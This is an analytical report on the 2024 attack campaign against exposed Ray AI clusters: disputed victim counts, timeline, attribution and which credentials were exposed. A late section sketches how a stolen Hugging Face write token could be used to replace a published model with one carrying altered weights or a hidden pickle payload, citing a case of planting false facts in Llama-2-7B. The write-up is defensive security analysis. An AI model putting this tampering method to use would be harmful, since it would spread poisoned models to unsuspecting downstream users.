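Oligo Security referred to "thousands" of compromised servers in the title of its March 2024 report. In the text it described hundreds of compromised clusters and hundreds of exposed companies, but in the summary it wrote that "thousands of companies and servers" were exposed. That phrase counts companies and servers together, so it could describe a few hundred companies with a few thousand servers.

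Oligo's researchers gave journalists more numbers that week. Avi Lumelsky, who co-wrote the report, said in Help Net Security's *AI framework vulnerability is being used to compromise enterprise servers (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) that they had seen hundreds of compromised clusters "in the past three weeks alone", each with a public IP address. In a statement for TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, Oligo put the number of exposed IP addresses at around 500. The team also told Forbes about three large victims and dozens of smaller ones, according to Audacy's *Hackers may have breached ‘very well-known, large organizations’ through Slack and OpenAI*.

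| Figure | What it counts | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Servers | Compromised | Oligo Security, title |
| Hundreds | Clusters | Compromised | Oligo Security, text |
| Hundreds | Companies | Exposed | Oligo Security, text |
| Thousands | Companies and servers together | Exposed | Oligo Security, summary |
| About 500 | Public IP addresses | Exposed | Oligo's statement to TechTarget |
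| 315 | Machines with a Ray dashboard | Exposed | Censys |
| Three, plus dozens | Large and smaller organisations | Victims, according to Oligo | Forbes interview, via Audacy |

### From hundreds of clusters to thousands of servers

The "servers" in Oligo's title are probably nodes. A cluster normally has one dashboard, on its head node, and the other nodes don't need public addresses. If Oligo saw only about 500 exposed addresses, thousands of servers can't each have been directly reachable. The numbers fit if Oligo counted every node in a compromised cluster. For example, 300 clusters averaging ten nodes would contain 3,000 servers.

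Counting this way is reasonable because an outsider who can submit a job to the head node can also run code on the other nodes. But the attackers may not have used every node. Oligo did not publish a stricter count that included only the machines on which someone had found an outsider's program.

Lumelsky's description of the clusters is harder to reconcile with the title. He told Help Net Security that most of them contained "hundreds to thousands of servers". If only 200 clusters were compromised, and just over half of them had 200 servers each, the total would still exceed 20,000. It seems unlikely that Oligo would understate its discovery so greatly in the title, so Lumelsky may have been thinking of the largest clusters.

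In the 2025 attacks, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a compromised cluster with more than a thousand active nodes. A few clusters of that size would alone bring the 2024 total into the thousands. This is consistent with the Forbes interview, in which the researchers said the three largest victims might have had thousands of compromised machines.

A cluster's size can also change over time. Ray's autoscaler can add nodes for a training run and remove them a few hours later, so the same cluster might have five nodes in the morning and fifty at night. Oligo did not publish the sizes of the clusters or the dates on which it counted their nodes, so nobody can check the total number of servers or Oligo's estimate that the machines were worth almost a billion dollars.

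### How Oligo could see the intrusions

Anyone who opens an exposed dashboard sees what its owner sees, which would include the commands and logs of any jobs an attacker had submitted. Lumelsky told Help Net Security that traces in the Jobs API showed "exactly how the attackers did what they did".

Besides job lists, some images in Oligo Security's report show a machine's command history, the environment variables of a Ray process, a readout of the graphics processors and open connections to mining pools. Oligo did not explain how it obtained each of these. The attackers' jobs may have printed some of this information to logs that anyone could read, and owners whom Oligo helped may have supplied the rest.

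How far we can trust the count depends on how Oligo got this information. Checking the job lists of hundreds of clusters is fairly quick, but examining the running programs on each one takes longer, so Oligo may have studied a few clusters closely and classified the others by their job lists. It did not publish the test it used to decide that a cluster was compromised.

Oligo would have missed any cluster that its owner had shut down or put behind a firewall before the researchers looked. There could be many of these, because companies often rent machines for one project and then delete them. The "hundreds" that Lumelsky mentioned came from three weeks at the end of a campaign that Oligo dates back seven months.

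Records could also disappear from clusters that were still running. By default, Ray keeps its job records in the head node's memory, so a restart normally erases them. Intruders could erase them too. Berenice Flores Garcia of Bishop Fox, whom TechTarget quoted, had warned in November 2023 that the missing login let outsiders delete existing jobs. Oligo was therefore more likely to find attackers who hadn't deleted their job records.

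Other problems could have made the count too high. Cloud providers often give a machine a new public address after a restart, so a researcher who counted addresses over several weeks could count one cluster twice. A harmless job from another security researcher could also look like the first step of an attack. Miners and reverse shells are much clearer evidence of compromise. Oligo found one or the other on most of the clusters it identified but did not give the exact share.

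Some of the apparent victims may also have been honeypots, decoy machines that researchers use to attract and record attacks. A decoy that imitated Ray would receive the same malicious jobs as a real cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledged in 2025 that some of the exposed Ray servers were honeypots. Oligo's 2024 report does not mention honeypots or any attempt to exclude them.

Honeypots could have inflated the count of compromised clusters, though they were probably less common in early 2024, when few people were paying attention to the flaw. They are unlikely to explain the intrusions that Oligo documented in most detail. Researchers sometimes plant fake passwords as bait, but they would rarely pay for scarce graphics processors or run a working AI service for real users on a decoy.

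### What Censys counted

The best check on Oligo's figures from the time of the disclosure is Censys's count of 315 "affected" hosts worldwide on 28 March 2024, two days after Oligo published its report. Censys had searched its scans for Ray dashboards open to the internet, so the count includes exposed hosts whether or not they were compromised.

Each host in this count roughly corresponds to one cluster, because Censys could see the machine that served the dashboard but usually not the worker nodes behind it. The figure is therefore compatible with thousands of compromised machines, but it would be hard to reconcile with thousands of separately exposed clusters unless most of them had gone offline in the preceding days.

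Censys could not tell which version of Ray the hosts were running. This matters little, because newer versions lacked the login too.

Censys also reported in its advisory that 77% of the hosts, or about 243, had an exposed login page, which is puzzling because Ray's dashboard had no login. Tenable, a vulnerability scanner company, described the dashboard as "purposely lacking authentication features" in *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), a test for the flaw that it released that April.

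The login pages must therefore have come from other software, or Censys must have misclassified the pages. Some owners may have put a proxy with a login in front of Ray, but such a proxy would usually hide the dashboard and make it difficult for Censys to recognise Ray at all. The login pages may instead have belonged to different programs on the same machines. Censys gave the percentage by host and did not specify the port, and a machine that runs Ray may well run a code editor or a monitoring tool too.

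If every login page protected Ray, only about 72 of the 315 hosts would have accepted jobs from strangers, but all 315 might have done so if the pages belonged to other programs. Censys also found three hosts with exposed file directories, but did not describe what was in them.

Censys found fewer systems than the 500 or so addresses that Oligo reported, which isn't surprising. Oligo had already helped several companies close their clusters, according to Help Net Security, and other owners may have reacted to the news. Censys and Oligo may also have identified Ray differently or counted over different periods. Still, both figures are in the hundreds, which makes Oligo's claim about the number of clusters more plausible.

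If Oligo's two figures cover the same systems, at least two in five of the exposed clusters had already been broken into, since "hundreds" means at least 200 of the 500 addresses. But the figures may cover different periods, and Oligo did not calculate a share.

Censys also mentioned thousands of compromises in its advisory, but it took that number from Oligo. No other firm seems to have published an independent scan from those weeks.

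### Why the 2025 figures don't settle the 2024 count

In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed, compared with "the few thousand" that Oligo had observed in its first investigation. Elsewhere in the same article, they gave a figure of more than 200,000 and called it a tenfold increase, which would put the earlier number at about 20,000. Together with Oligo's 2024 statement and the Censys scan, the article brings the number of different starting figures to four: 315, about 500, a few thousand and about 20,000.

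Different units may explain part of the gap. The "few thousand" could be the nodes mentioned in Oligo's original title, now described as exposed servers. The tenfold increase appears in the caption to a map from the search engine Shodan, and the accompanying chart begins in April 2024, after the campaign Oligo reported. Lumelsky and Elbaz did not give the number from which the increase was measured.

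The 2025 total is also a poor measure of the number of real clusters. CyberScoop's *Hackers turn open-source AI framework into global cryptojacking operation* noted that Oligo had confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, and that an unknown number were honeypots. For early 2024, Oligo's and Censys's figures from the time are more useful than an estimate worked backwards from the 2025 total.

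### From clusters to companies

Companies are much harder to count than clusters. One company can own several clusters, and one cluster can run a service for many other companies. A cluster's public address often doesn't identify the owner, because it may be registered to the cloud provider. Oligo told TechTarget that its 500 addresses "could equate to hundreds of organizations", but that the actual number was difficult to estimate.

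Many news reports left out this uncertainty. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development collected some of the headlines in its AI incident database, in the entry *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024). Forbes reported that hackers had breached the AI servers of hundreds of companies, Ars Technica that they had hacked thousands of servers, and The Register that "thousands" of firms were vulnerable. According to an AI-generated summary at the top of the entry, attackers gained access to data and computing power "across thousands of companies".

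No figure from Oligo supports that last version. The closest is its statement that thousands of companies and servers were exposed, which SC Media, a security trade publication, reported as an attack that "has impacted" them. The following month, VentureBeat repeated its claim about thousands of companies, then gave the Censys count of 315 hosts later in the same article without explaining the difference. By contrast, SecurityWeek's *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters* used the figure that Oligo's evidence best supports.

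### Sectors and countries

Oligo Security named education, cryptocurrency and biopharma in its summary, and later listed medical companies, video analytics companies and "elite educational institutions" among the affected organisations. It did not give the number or share of victims in any sector, and biopharma and medical companies may overlap. MITRE ATT&CK repeats the three sectors from the summary and adds no cases of its own.

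Oligo also did not explain how it identified the clusters' owners. The dashboards may have contained clues, such as the names of projects, databases or storage folders. If Oligo relied on those clues, clusters with revealing names would have been easier to assign to a sector, so the list may not represent the victims as a whole.

There is even less information about the victims' countries. Oligo wrote only that the compromised servers were all over the world. Its report ends with a graphic of IP locations, but the graphic directly follows a list of the attackers' addresses and domains, so it probably doesn't show the victims.

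Censys named the Netherlands, Afghanistan, the United States, China and Belgium as the countries with the most exposed hosts, without giving a number for each. The location of an IP address usually indicates where the machine is, but its owner may be elsewhere. Google, for example, has large data centres in the Netherlands and Belgium, where companies from any country can rent machines. Afghanistan has few data centres, so its second place is odd and may come from an error in the location data.

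### The unnamed victims

According to Audacy, Oligo's researchers told Forbes that at least three of the victims were "very well-known, large organizations". They would not name the three, and mentioned dozens of smaller victims. The Forbes headline gave a much higher figure, hundreds of companies. Perhaps Oligo could identify the owners of only some clusters, or many of the clusters had the same owners.

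Forbes also asked Slack for comment, because Oligo had found Slack tokens on the machines. A Slack spokesperson called it "an unfortunate incident" and expressed sympathy for "any customers that were impacted". This statement does not confirm that Slack knew of a particular victim.

Because Oligo withheld the victims' names, some writers seem to have substituted well-known Ray users. Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-8933 · Anyscale · Anyscale Ray* (2023), an entry in a security company's vulnerability database, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI as affected companies. Anyscale listed all three as Ray users, but Oligo did not report a break-in at any of them. Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks* likewise placed the attackers inside "major tech companies". One or more of the three household names could be a technology company, but Oligo did not specify.

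Anyscale couldn't name any victims either, and told Help Net Security that no users or customers had reported malicious activity. We would expect this from its paying customers, because Anyscale's hosted platform checks who is calling Ray's interfaces. But anyone can run the open-source version without telling Anyscale, and an owner who discovered a miner had no obligation to report it. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence against a large campaign.

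Oligo had good reason to withhold the victims' names in March 2024, when some of the clusters were still open and a name could have led other attackers to them. No victim appears to have come forward since then, and nobody else seems to have named one publicly. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz again described the victims only as coming from "a variety of sectors".

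## How long did the intrusions last, and was one group behind them?

Oligo Security published exact dates for only two of the traces that attackers left on Ray clusters: a reverse shell on 5 September 2023 and a cryptominer on 21 February 2024. Its claim that the attacks had gone on for seven months depends on the earlier date. Oligo also believed that the same attackers were behind the intrusions because it saw similarities between the clusters, but it did not describe those similarities.

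### The timeline

Security researchers were already reporting Ray's lack of a login at the time of the first known intrusion. Bishop Fox contacted Anyscale about it on 28 August 2023, and Bryce Bearchell sent Protect AI a report on a related attack route two days later. MITRE reserved a CVE number for the flaw on 13 November but did not publish the entry until 28 November, according to its official record, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023).

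| Date | Event | Days from 5 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2023 | Bishop Fox notifies Anyscale | 8 before |
| 5 September 2023 | Earliest sign of an attack that Oligo reported | 0 |
| 16 November 2023 | Protect AI publishes a working Metasploit module | 72 after |
| 28 November 2023 | CVE-2023-48022 becomes public | 84 after |
| 21 February 2024 | Attackers install the first miner that Oligo noticed | 169 after |
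| 26 March 2024 | Oligo publishes its report | 203 after |

Oligo's figure of "at least 7 months" comes from the 203 days between the first sign and the report. That is a little over six and a half months, so Oligo rounded up. A full seven months would have ended on 5 April.

Oligo Security published its report only 34 days after the date it gave for the first miner. "First" may mean the earliest miner on any cluster or just the first one its researchers found, in which case others could have been older. Oligo gave no exact date for any trace from the 169 days between the reverse shell and the miner. Attackers may have broken into clusters steadily throughout the autumn and winter, or there may have been a few early intrusions, followed by many more once the flaw was public.

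### What happened on 5 September?

In the main text of its report, Oligo based the September date on public records of internet scans. After finding the February miner, its researchers looked up an IP address in those records and found that it had been accepting connections on "the target port" since 5 September. Oligo took this as a sign that the breach "might have started" before the flaw was public.

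Oligo didn't specify the port or whose address it was. If the address belonged to the victim and the port was the Ray dashboard's, the record is evidence that the cluster was exposed from September, but not that anyone broke in before February. Even the exposure is uncertain, because cloud providers reassign addresses and a different customer may have been using this one in September.

Better evidence appears further down the report, in the caption of a screenshot described as the oldest record Oligo had seen of a reverse shell on a Ray cluster, "executed on September 5th, 2023". Opening a reverse shell requires running code on the machine, so this would be evidence of a compromise by then, if Oligo dated it correctly.

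The exact match between the two dates is odd, since a scanning service and a compromised cluster keep independent records. Perhaps an owner put a cluster online that day and an attacker found it within hours. The address may instead have belonged to the attackers' own server, which had to accept connections for the reverse shell to work. Or Oligo may have taken the shell's date from the scanning record, which would leave only one piece of evidence for September. If the shell began as a job, its start time in Ray's job history could settle this, but Oligo did not explain how it dated the screenshot.

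Oligo considered the shell an attack, though the person who opened it may have been a tester hired to break into the system. An unauthorised researcher would have had little reason to open a shell instead of running a harmless command.

Based on the caption, someone was probably exploiting exposed Ray clusters by early September 2023. The attacks may have started earlier, since restarts could have erased records of older intrusions.

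### How long attackers stayed on a machine

Oligo made a stronger claim about individual victims, that some machines "were compromised for at least 7 months". A reverse shell on 5 September shows that an attacker had access to one cluster that day. To show that the compromise lasted until March, Oligo would have needed later traces from the same cluster, such as a connection still open or jobs spread over several months. It found active reverse shells during its investigation but did not report when they started.

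Attackers could return through the open port, so a cluster could be exposed for seven months even if they used it for only a few hours. The whole period matters to an owner trying to work out what an intruder could have copied, but only the hours when a miner was running count towards an estimate of how much mining took place.

Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that one reverse shell in the 2025 attacks stayed open for 22 hours. Oligo's report contains no comparably precise figure for 2023 or 2024.

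The end of the campaign is even less certain than its start. MITRE ATT&CK lists it as "last seen" in March 2024, but that is only the month Oligo published its findings. Some companies were still exposed then, and nobody reported that the attackers had stopped. Lumelsky and Elbaz later wrote that the operation they uncovered in 2025 could have been active since September 2024. Attacks may well have continued between March and September, though neither of Oligo's reports documents any.

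### How the September date became a fact

Several later accounts were less cautious than Oligo. SecurityWeek wrote that criminals had been exploiting Ray's lack of a login "since at least September 2023", then quoted Oligo's "might have started" a few paragraphs later. The Record repeated that some devices had been compromised for at least seven months. MITRE ATT&CK lists September 2023 as "first seen" without a caveat.

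*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of security in machine-learning systems, changed Oligo's claim to say that attackers stole "more than $1 billion worth of data in September 2023". Oligo's figure was slightly under $1 billion and referred to machines and computing power, not stolen data. The earliest sign of an attack dates from September 2023, but Oligo did not date any data theft to that month.

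Official databases provide little independent support for the dates. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assesses whether attackers are using a flaw or whether only a demonstration exists. On 29 March 2024, three days after Oligo's report, CISA still rated this flaw "poc", for proof of concept, according to *CVE-2023-48022 (GCVE-0-2023-48022)* (2023), a vulnerability entry from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. The analyst may not have seen the report or may have wanted more evidence, so the rating is weak evidence against Oligo's account. The OECD incident entry states that "independent researchers" had confirmed the exploitation, but this apparently means researchers independent of Anyscale, namely Oligo's own team.

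### How attackers could have known before the CVE

If the September date is right, exploitation began 84 days before the CVE entry appeared. Security teams often call a flaw that attackers use before its disclosure a "zero-day". Attacking Ray didn't require the secret knowledge that this term suggests. Its documentation explained how to send a program to a cluster, and the same steps worked on a stranger's cluster if its port was open. Someone who used Ray at work could have realised this without looking for a flaw.

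Researchers starting from scratch also found the problem quickly. According to Protect AI's article on the campaign, its researcher Dan McInerney and an outside collaborator, Sierra Haex, set aside an afternoon to examine Ray and found several serious flaws in less than an hour. One, discovered by Haex, was that Ray would run code for someone who hadn't logged in. Another outsider, Harry Ha, had started even earlier. According to Bishop Fox, he reported the dashboard's request-forgery flaw to Protect AI in July 2022, more than a year before the first known intrusion.

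Oligo, Bishop Fox and Protect AI published no evidence of a leak, although the first reverse shell came only eight days after Bishop Fox's message to Anyscale. Several people found the problem independently that summer, so an attacker could have done so too. The short gap may also partly reflect which records survived until Oligo looked.

Publication probably helped later attackers more than the first ones. Before 16 November, an attacker had to write the job request or adapt Ray's own tools. After that date, Protect AI's public collection included a Metasploit module to submit the job, as well as templates and a scanning script for defenders to find vulnerable systems. These tools let companies test their own clusters but also let attackers exploit Ray without understanding it. The February miner appeared 97 days after the module, but we have too few dated intrusions to tell whether attacks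 increased after the module's release.

An owner who closed the port on the day the CVE appeared could already have had an intruder for weeks. To rule that out, the owner would also have had to check logs from before November.

### Why Oligo suspected one group

Oligo wrote that "some patterns" across the compromised clusters indicated that the same attackers had targeted them. It did not describe the patterns or say how many clusters shared them. In the next paragraph it referred to "crypto-mining campaigns", which could mean there was more than one operation.

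A shared cryptocurrency wallet would be the best evidence linking two intrusions, because attackers have no obvious reason to send their proceeds to a stranger. Oligo published one Zephyr wallet and one email address, but described each as coming from the logs of "a compromised machine". Finding the same wallet on many clusters would strongly suggest a single operator, but Oligo did not report how many clusters it appeared on, so the published wallet does not link any two of them.

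The rest of Oligo's list of indicators (traces that defenders can search for) fits either explanation. Its endpoints for the reverse shells include three IP addresses, an Interactsh address and a public tunnelling service, which relays connections to a computer elsewhere. The miners used pools run by at least five different operators. One group might spread its work like this to mine different currencies or to survive the loss of a server, but several unrelated groups would leave a similar mixture.

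Shared tools are weak evidence that one group was behind the intrusions, because the miners, the callback service and the privilege-escalation script were available to anyone. After November, two unconnected attackers could even have used the same Metasploit module.

One of Oligo's screenshots apparently shows several copies of the XMRig miner, only one of them running as root. If they were on the same machine, they would have competed for its processors, so a single careful attacker would have gained little by running them all. Different attackers may have installed them, or one attacker may have sent the same job more than once. Comparing the wallets in the copies' settings could have distinguished these cases, but Oligo did not do this in its text.

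Oligo also believed that the attackers were "probably part of a well-established hacking group", because of the scale of the attacks and "the chain of events". Scale is weak evidence of a group, since one person can send the same job to thousands of addresses. Oligo didn't explain what it meant by the chain of events, but it may have meant the early start. Someone who exploited Ray in September, before a public module existed, was looking for new targets instead of waiting for other people's tools. That suggests some experience, but not necessarily a large or long-standing group, and the person who opened the September shell may have had nothing to do with the February miner.

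The Record noted that nobody had identified the hackers. MITRE ATT&CK treats the intrusions as one campaign but does not link it to any known group. The mining-pool account that Oligo found does little to identify them, because anyone can open one without proof of identity. Tracing the payments would also be difficult, since Zephyr is designed to hide who pays whom.

### Rival attackers in 2025

The later attacks show that several groups can use the same exposed clusters at once. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found scripts that shut down other people's miners on the same machine. The scripts stopped any program that had the name of a common miner or used more than a quarter of the processor's capacity, except the attackers' own miner, which they identified by the name of its pool. They also blocked connections to rival pools so that a competitor who returned would earn nothing.

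Oligo's 2024 report doesn't mention any such fighting between attackers. There may have been fewer attackers then, or they may not have noticed one another. Still, the clusters accepted jobs from anyone, so an intruder could keep others out only by closing the port or blocking them. It would be surprising if only one group had found hundreds of these clusters, especially after the flaw and a working module became public. Most likely, one or more attackers each compromised many clusters, while others broke into some of the same machines or different ones. The published evidence isn't enough to determine how the victims were divided among them.

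Lumelsky and Elbaz attributed the 2025 attacks to "entirely new threat actors" with different techniques. They named one of these actors IronErn440, after an account on the code-sharing site GitLab where the attackers kept their programs. SecurityWeek described IronErn440 as one of several groups then exploiting Ray.

Oligo's lists of indicators from 2024 and 2025 partly support treating the attackers as separate groups. The lists share no IP addresses, wallets or mining pools, and the only domain on both is the public one for Interactsh. But attackers can replace all of these in a year and a half. Lumelsky and Elbaz found a note about a "NEW POOL & WALLET" in one of IronErn440's files and concluded that the group had been changing its addresses for a long time. The people behind the 2025 attacks may well have been new to Ray, but a different wallet doesn't prove it.

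## Which credentials and data were exposed, and which were taken?

Oligo Security found evidence that attackers took password-hash files from Linux machines in Ray clusters. Its researchers also found database passwords, SSH keys, cloud logins and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack on compromised clusters, but published no evidence that anyone had copied or used them. Owners still had good reason to treat them all as stolen, because an intruder who can run programs on a machine can usually read secrets like these.

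In its inventory, Oligo Security wrote that attackers "have stolen" password hashes, that its researchers "found" tokens and keys, and that an attacker "could" steal models. MITRE's ATLAS entry on the campaign similarly distinguishes the credentials that researchers observed from the models that attackers could have collected.

| Item | What Oligo reported | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Password hashes | Job histories show successful reads of the file | Attackers seen taking it |
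| SSH keys | Researchers found several private keys | Found where attackers had access |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack tokens | Researchers found tokens for all four services | Found where attackers had access |
| Database passwords | Logins for production databases were exposed | Found where attackers had access |
| Cloud accounts | Access to AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and Lambda Labs | Found where attackers had access, with few details |
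| Kubernetes | Access to the Kubernetes API | Found where attackers had access, with few details |
| Contents of databases | Attackers could download, change or encrypt them | Named only as a possibility |
| Models | Attackers could steal or alter them | Named only as a possibility |
| Training datasets | AI clusters usually have access to them | Named only as a possibility |

The middle group probably includes some thefts. They could have gone unnoticed because copying a token leaves the original in place, and a command typed into a reverse shell doesn't appear in Ray's job history. Oligo did not publish how many tokens it found, how many clusters they came from or whether they still worked.

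### Logins for machines and databases

A job history that shows a successful read of the password-hash file is good evidence that the file's contents left the machine, or at least that they were exposed, because anyone who found the open port could read a job's output. Reading that file is also the only credential theft among the techniques that MITRE ATT&CK lists for the campaign.

A password hash is the output of a calculation that is easy to run but impractical to reverse. A thief has to guess passwords, run each guess through the same calculation and look for a match. This works well against short or common passwords but poorly against long random ones. A stolen hash loses its value once the user changes the password.

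Some of the stolen password files may have contained only placeholders instead of hashes, because cloud machines and containers often have no passwords and people log in with SSH keys. Reading such a file is also a quick way to check for root access, so the attackers may have been testing their permissions rather than collecting passwords.

The private SSH keys were potentially more useful. Some were probably on the clusters because Ray's head node uses a key to log in to the other nodes, and engineers also use SSH keys to download private code. Oligo warned that a key might give access to other machines built from the same image. An image is a saved copy of a machine's disk, from which a company can start many identical machines. If the image contains the matching public key, all of those machines accept the same private key.

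An ordinary SSH key doesn't expire. To cancel it, the owner has to remove the public key from every machine that accepts it. Until then, a thief could return even after the owner had closed Ray's port, as long as the firewall allowed SSH connections.

The clusters held database passwords because training jobs and live AI services read company records. Oligo wrote that attackers could use the passwords to silently download complete databases and, on some machines, to change the data or encrypt it for ransom. This depended on the database account's permissions, since a read-only account can copy every table it is allowed to see but can't alter anything. Many companies accept database connections only from their own network, but that would not have stopped an intruder working from one of their Ray nodes.

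Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that in the 2025 attacks, attackers extracted the login for a MySQL database from the environment variables and configuration files of Ray jobs. The login gave full administrative control of the database, which supported a live application. They did not report that anyone had copied the database.

### Cloud accounts and Kubernetes

Oligo listed access to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds and to Lambda Labs, which rents out machines with graphics processors. The only detail its inventory gives about this access is that many clusters ran as root. Root lets a program read any cloud login saved on the machine, but the permissions attached to that login determine what the program can do in the company's cloud account. SecurityWeek blurred the difference between machine access and cloud access by writing that root privileges provided access to sensitive cloud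 services.

Attackers with enough permissions could do damage well beyond the cluster. VentureBeat's fuller version of Oligo's list included customer databases, code and other secrets that attackers might reach through the cloud account. Owners who had kept Ray's broad default permissions on Amazon's cloud would have been particularly vulnerable.

The risk also depended on how long the credentials lasted. Temporary credentials for a machine's cloud role expire within hours, but an intruder can request new ones while still on the machine. Long-lived access keys work until the owner disables or deletes them. Ray's guide for Amazon's cloud shows how to save credentials in a file before launching a cluster, and its example includes a session token, so those credentials are temporary. The guide has developers launch the cluster from a local computer, so the file wouldn't necessarily be on the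 cluster. An engineer who copied it there to get a job working would have exposed it to intruders.

Programs use the Kubernetes API to start and stop containers and to read stored secrets. By default, each container gets a token for this API, with the permissions the administrator has given the container's service account. Many service accounts have very few permissions, but according to Oligo, attackers with broader permissions could infect other workloads and steal Kubernetes secrets, which often include other applications' passwords.

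In newer versions of Kubernetes, a container's token stops working when the owner deletes the container, but any passwords the intruder has already read remain valid until someone changes them.

### Tokens for outside services

A company that uses OpenAI's models in its own software pays by usage, and the token identifies the account to charge. Oligo warned that thieves could drain a victim's credits. The company can cap the loss by setting a spending limit and stop it by cancelling the token. Oligo told OpenAI about the tokens it found.

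Programs on a training cluster can use Slack tokens to post a message when a long run finishes or fails. Oligo wrote that attackers could use the tokens to read a company's messages or post in certain channels. An attacker who can read messages might find passwords that colleagues have sent each other. Posting access alone is less dangerous, though employees might still trust a link from a familiar bot.

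It is less clear why the clusters held Stripe tokens, since training a model doesn't involve processing card payments. The clusters may also have run services for paying customers, or someone may have copied an application's entire settings into Ray. According to Oligo, attackers could use the tokens to drain payment accounts through transactions on Stripe's live platform. The amount they could take would have depended on the tokens' permissions and Stripe's fraud checks. Oligo did not report any fraudulent payments.

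Hugging Face tokens let programs download private models and upload new ones. The site's current guide, *User access tokens*, describes three kinds. A read token can download anything its owner can read, including their organisation's private models. A write token can also change models the owner is allowed to change. A fine-grained token covers only chosen resources, such as a single model, and Hugging Face recommends this kind for live applications because a leak does less harm.

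A read token would be enough to steal a company's private models from Hugging Face. Oligo wrote that some tokens it found could add models and overwrite existing ones, which requires write access.

Anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face token can now submit it to the site, which disables it immediately and emails the owner, but someone has to notice the leak first. Check Point Research (2025) described a collection of leaked credentials connected to 2,800 domains. Many of the credentials still worked, including OpenAI keys. Most of the collection had leaked after 2018, but some of the valid credentials dated back to 2009.

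Replacing a token also doesn't help if the intruder can read the new one. Microsoft (2026) described an attack on RAGFlow, a program that connects language models to a company's documents. The attackers inserted code into the part that handles AI providers' keys to intercept new keys as users added them. A Ray owner who replaced every token but overlooked a reverse shell could have had the new tokens stolen in the same way.

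### Models and datasets

Datasets and saved copies of models are usually stored on a cluster's disks or in storage it can access. Oligo pointed out that they are often proprietary and set a company apart from its competitors. According to MITRE's ATLAS entry, the researchers saw production workloads from several organisations running on the clusters.

Stealing a model can require fewer permissions than altering one. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that IBM's security testers carried out for clients. With read-only access to Amazon's file storage and to SageMaker, its service for building models, a tester could list a company's models and download one. Replacing the model also required permission to write to the file storage. Ray's default setup on Amazon's cloud allowed both reading and writing there, so an attacker could have stolen or altered a model kept in that storage.

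A thief could use a stolen model to build a competing product. Hawkins also noted that someone who has studied a model can design inputs to trick it, for example to get a payment past a fraud detector. The owner can't cancel a stolen model as they would a token, because a copy of the weights, the numbers that a model learns during training, keeps working.

The size of large models may have discouraged some thieves. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while an access token is a short piece of text. Copying the model takes longer and creates more network traffic that the owner could notice, although AI clusters routinely move large files.

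In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a compromised server connected to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets, which they described as several years of a company's work. Their claim that the archive would expand to petabytes is hard to believe, because model weights don't compress nearly that well. They wrote that attackers could steal models from such machines but did not report that anyone had copied the archive.

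### From a stolen token to an altered model

An attacker who steals one company's Hugging Face token can use it to harm many others, though Oligo did not report that this happened during the campaign.

Suppose a company publishes a speech-recognition model on Hugging Face and retrains it every month on a Ray cluster. An engineer stores a write token in an environment variable so each job can upload the new version.

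An intruder who runs a job on the cluster can read the environment variables and copy the company's Hugging Face token. The token works from any computer, so closing Ray's port doesn't cut off the intruder's access to the account. The intruder could download the company's model, change it and upload the altered version in its place.

Users' programs find a model by its author's name and the model's name, as Unit 42 explained in research on how attackers could take over abandoned names. In this example, both names are the same as before and the upload comes from the company's real account, so a program that always fetches the latest version would download the altered model as if it were a normal update.

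The intruder could have changed the weights so that the model misheard certain words. MITRE's ATLAS data includes a case of similar tampering, in which a researcher used an open-source tool to insert false facts into Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. The intruder could also have hidden a program in the model file. Some models are stored in pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads the file.

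The researcher in the MITRE case also used a hidden program. They set up a Hugging Face account that looked like a company's own, and employees joined it and uploaded private models. The researcher added remote-control software to one of the models, uploaded it again, and used the software to search environment variables and notebooks for more keys. A malicious intruder could use such keys to start the same process at another company.

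The company could have prevented the upload with a read-only token, and a fine-grained token would have protected any models it didn't cover. Users who had fixed their programs to an earlier version of a model would not receive the altered one. File formats that store only numbers can't carry a hidden program, but they don't protect against changed weights.

Hugging Face also scans for dangerous pickle files, but according to MITRE, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on the site that had evaded the scanner. Neither imitated a popular model, so this is evidence that harmful files can get onto Hugging Face, but not that attackers had replaced a trusted model.

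Once the company noticed, it could cancel the token and restore the original model, but it could not remove the altered copies people had already downloaded, and might not know who had them.

### Did attackers steal or alter any models?

According to the OECD's incident database, Ars Technica reported that attackers had tampered with AI models. Techzine wrote that the campaign had "led to manipulated models", but it gave no example and later acknowledged that the exact damage was difficult to quantify.

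Oligo wrote that AI workloads "were compromised", meaning that an attacker could affect a model's accuracy, steal it or infect it during training. An intruder can control a compromised workload without changing the model, and Oligo did not identify an altered model or describe any change to one.

Claims about stolen data also grew stronger as others repeated them. Oligo wrote that sensitive information had "been leaked via the compromised servers", which might mean only that outsiders could see it. The Record reported that hackers had leaked the information. SecurityWeek wrote that attackers were stealing database credentials, SSH keys and tokens, and an AI-generated explanation in the OECD database included AI models among the stolen data. Audacy was more careful, writing that attackers "could" use the leaked tokens to break into accounts.

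Oligo's own description also became stronger in 2025, when Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that the original attackers had used Ray servers to "steal secrets, and exfiltrate data from live AI workloads". They may have been relying on unpublished evidence from Oligo, but they gave no example from the 2024 investigation.

None of these accounts documents a stolen model, a copied database or a later break-in that used a credential from a Ray cluster. Such thefts could still have happened, since the evidence might exist only in a victim's database or network logs, which the victim would have had little reason to publish. Copying a machine's environment variables takes one short command, so it would be surprising if none of the attackers had done so. There is less reason to assume that they stole models, since they could make money from mining without finding a buyer.

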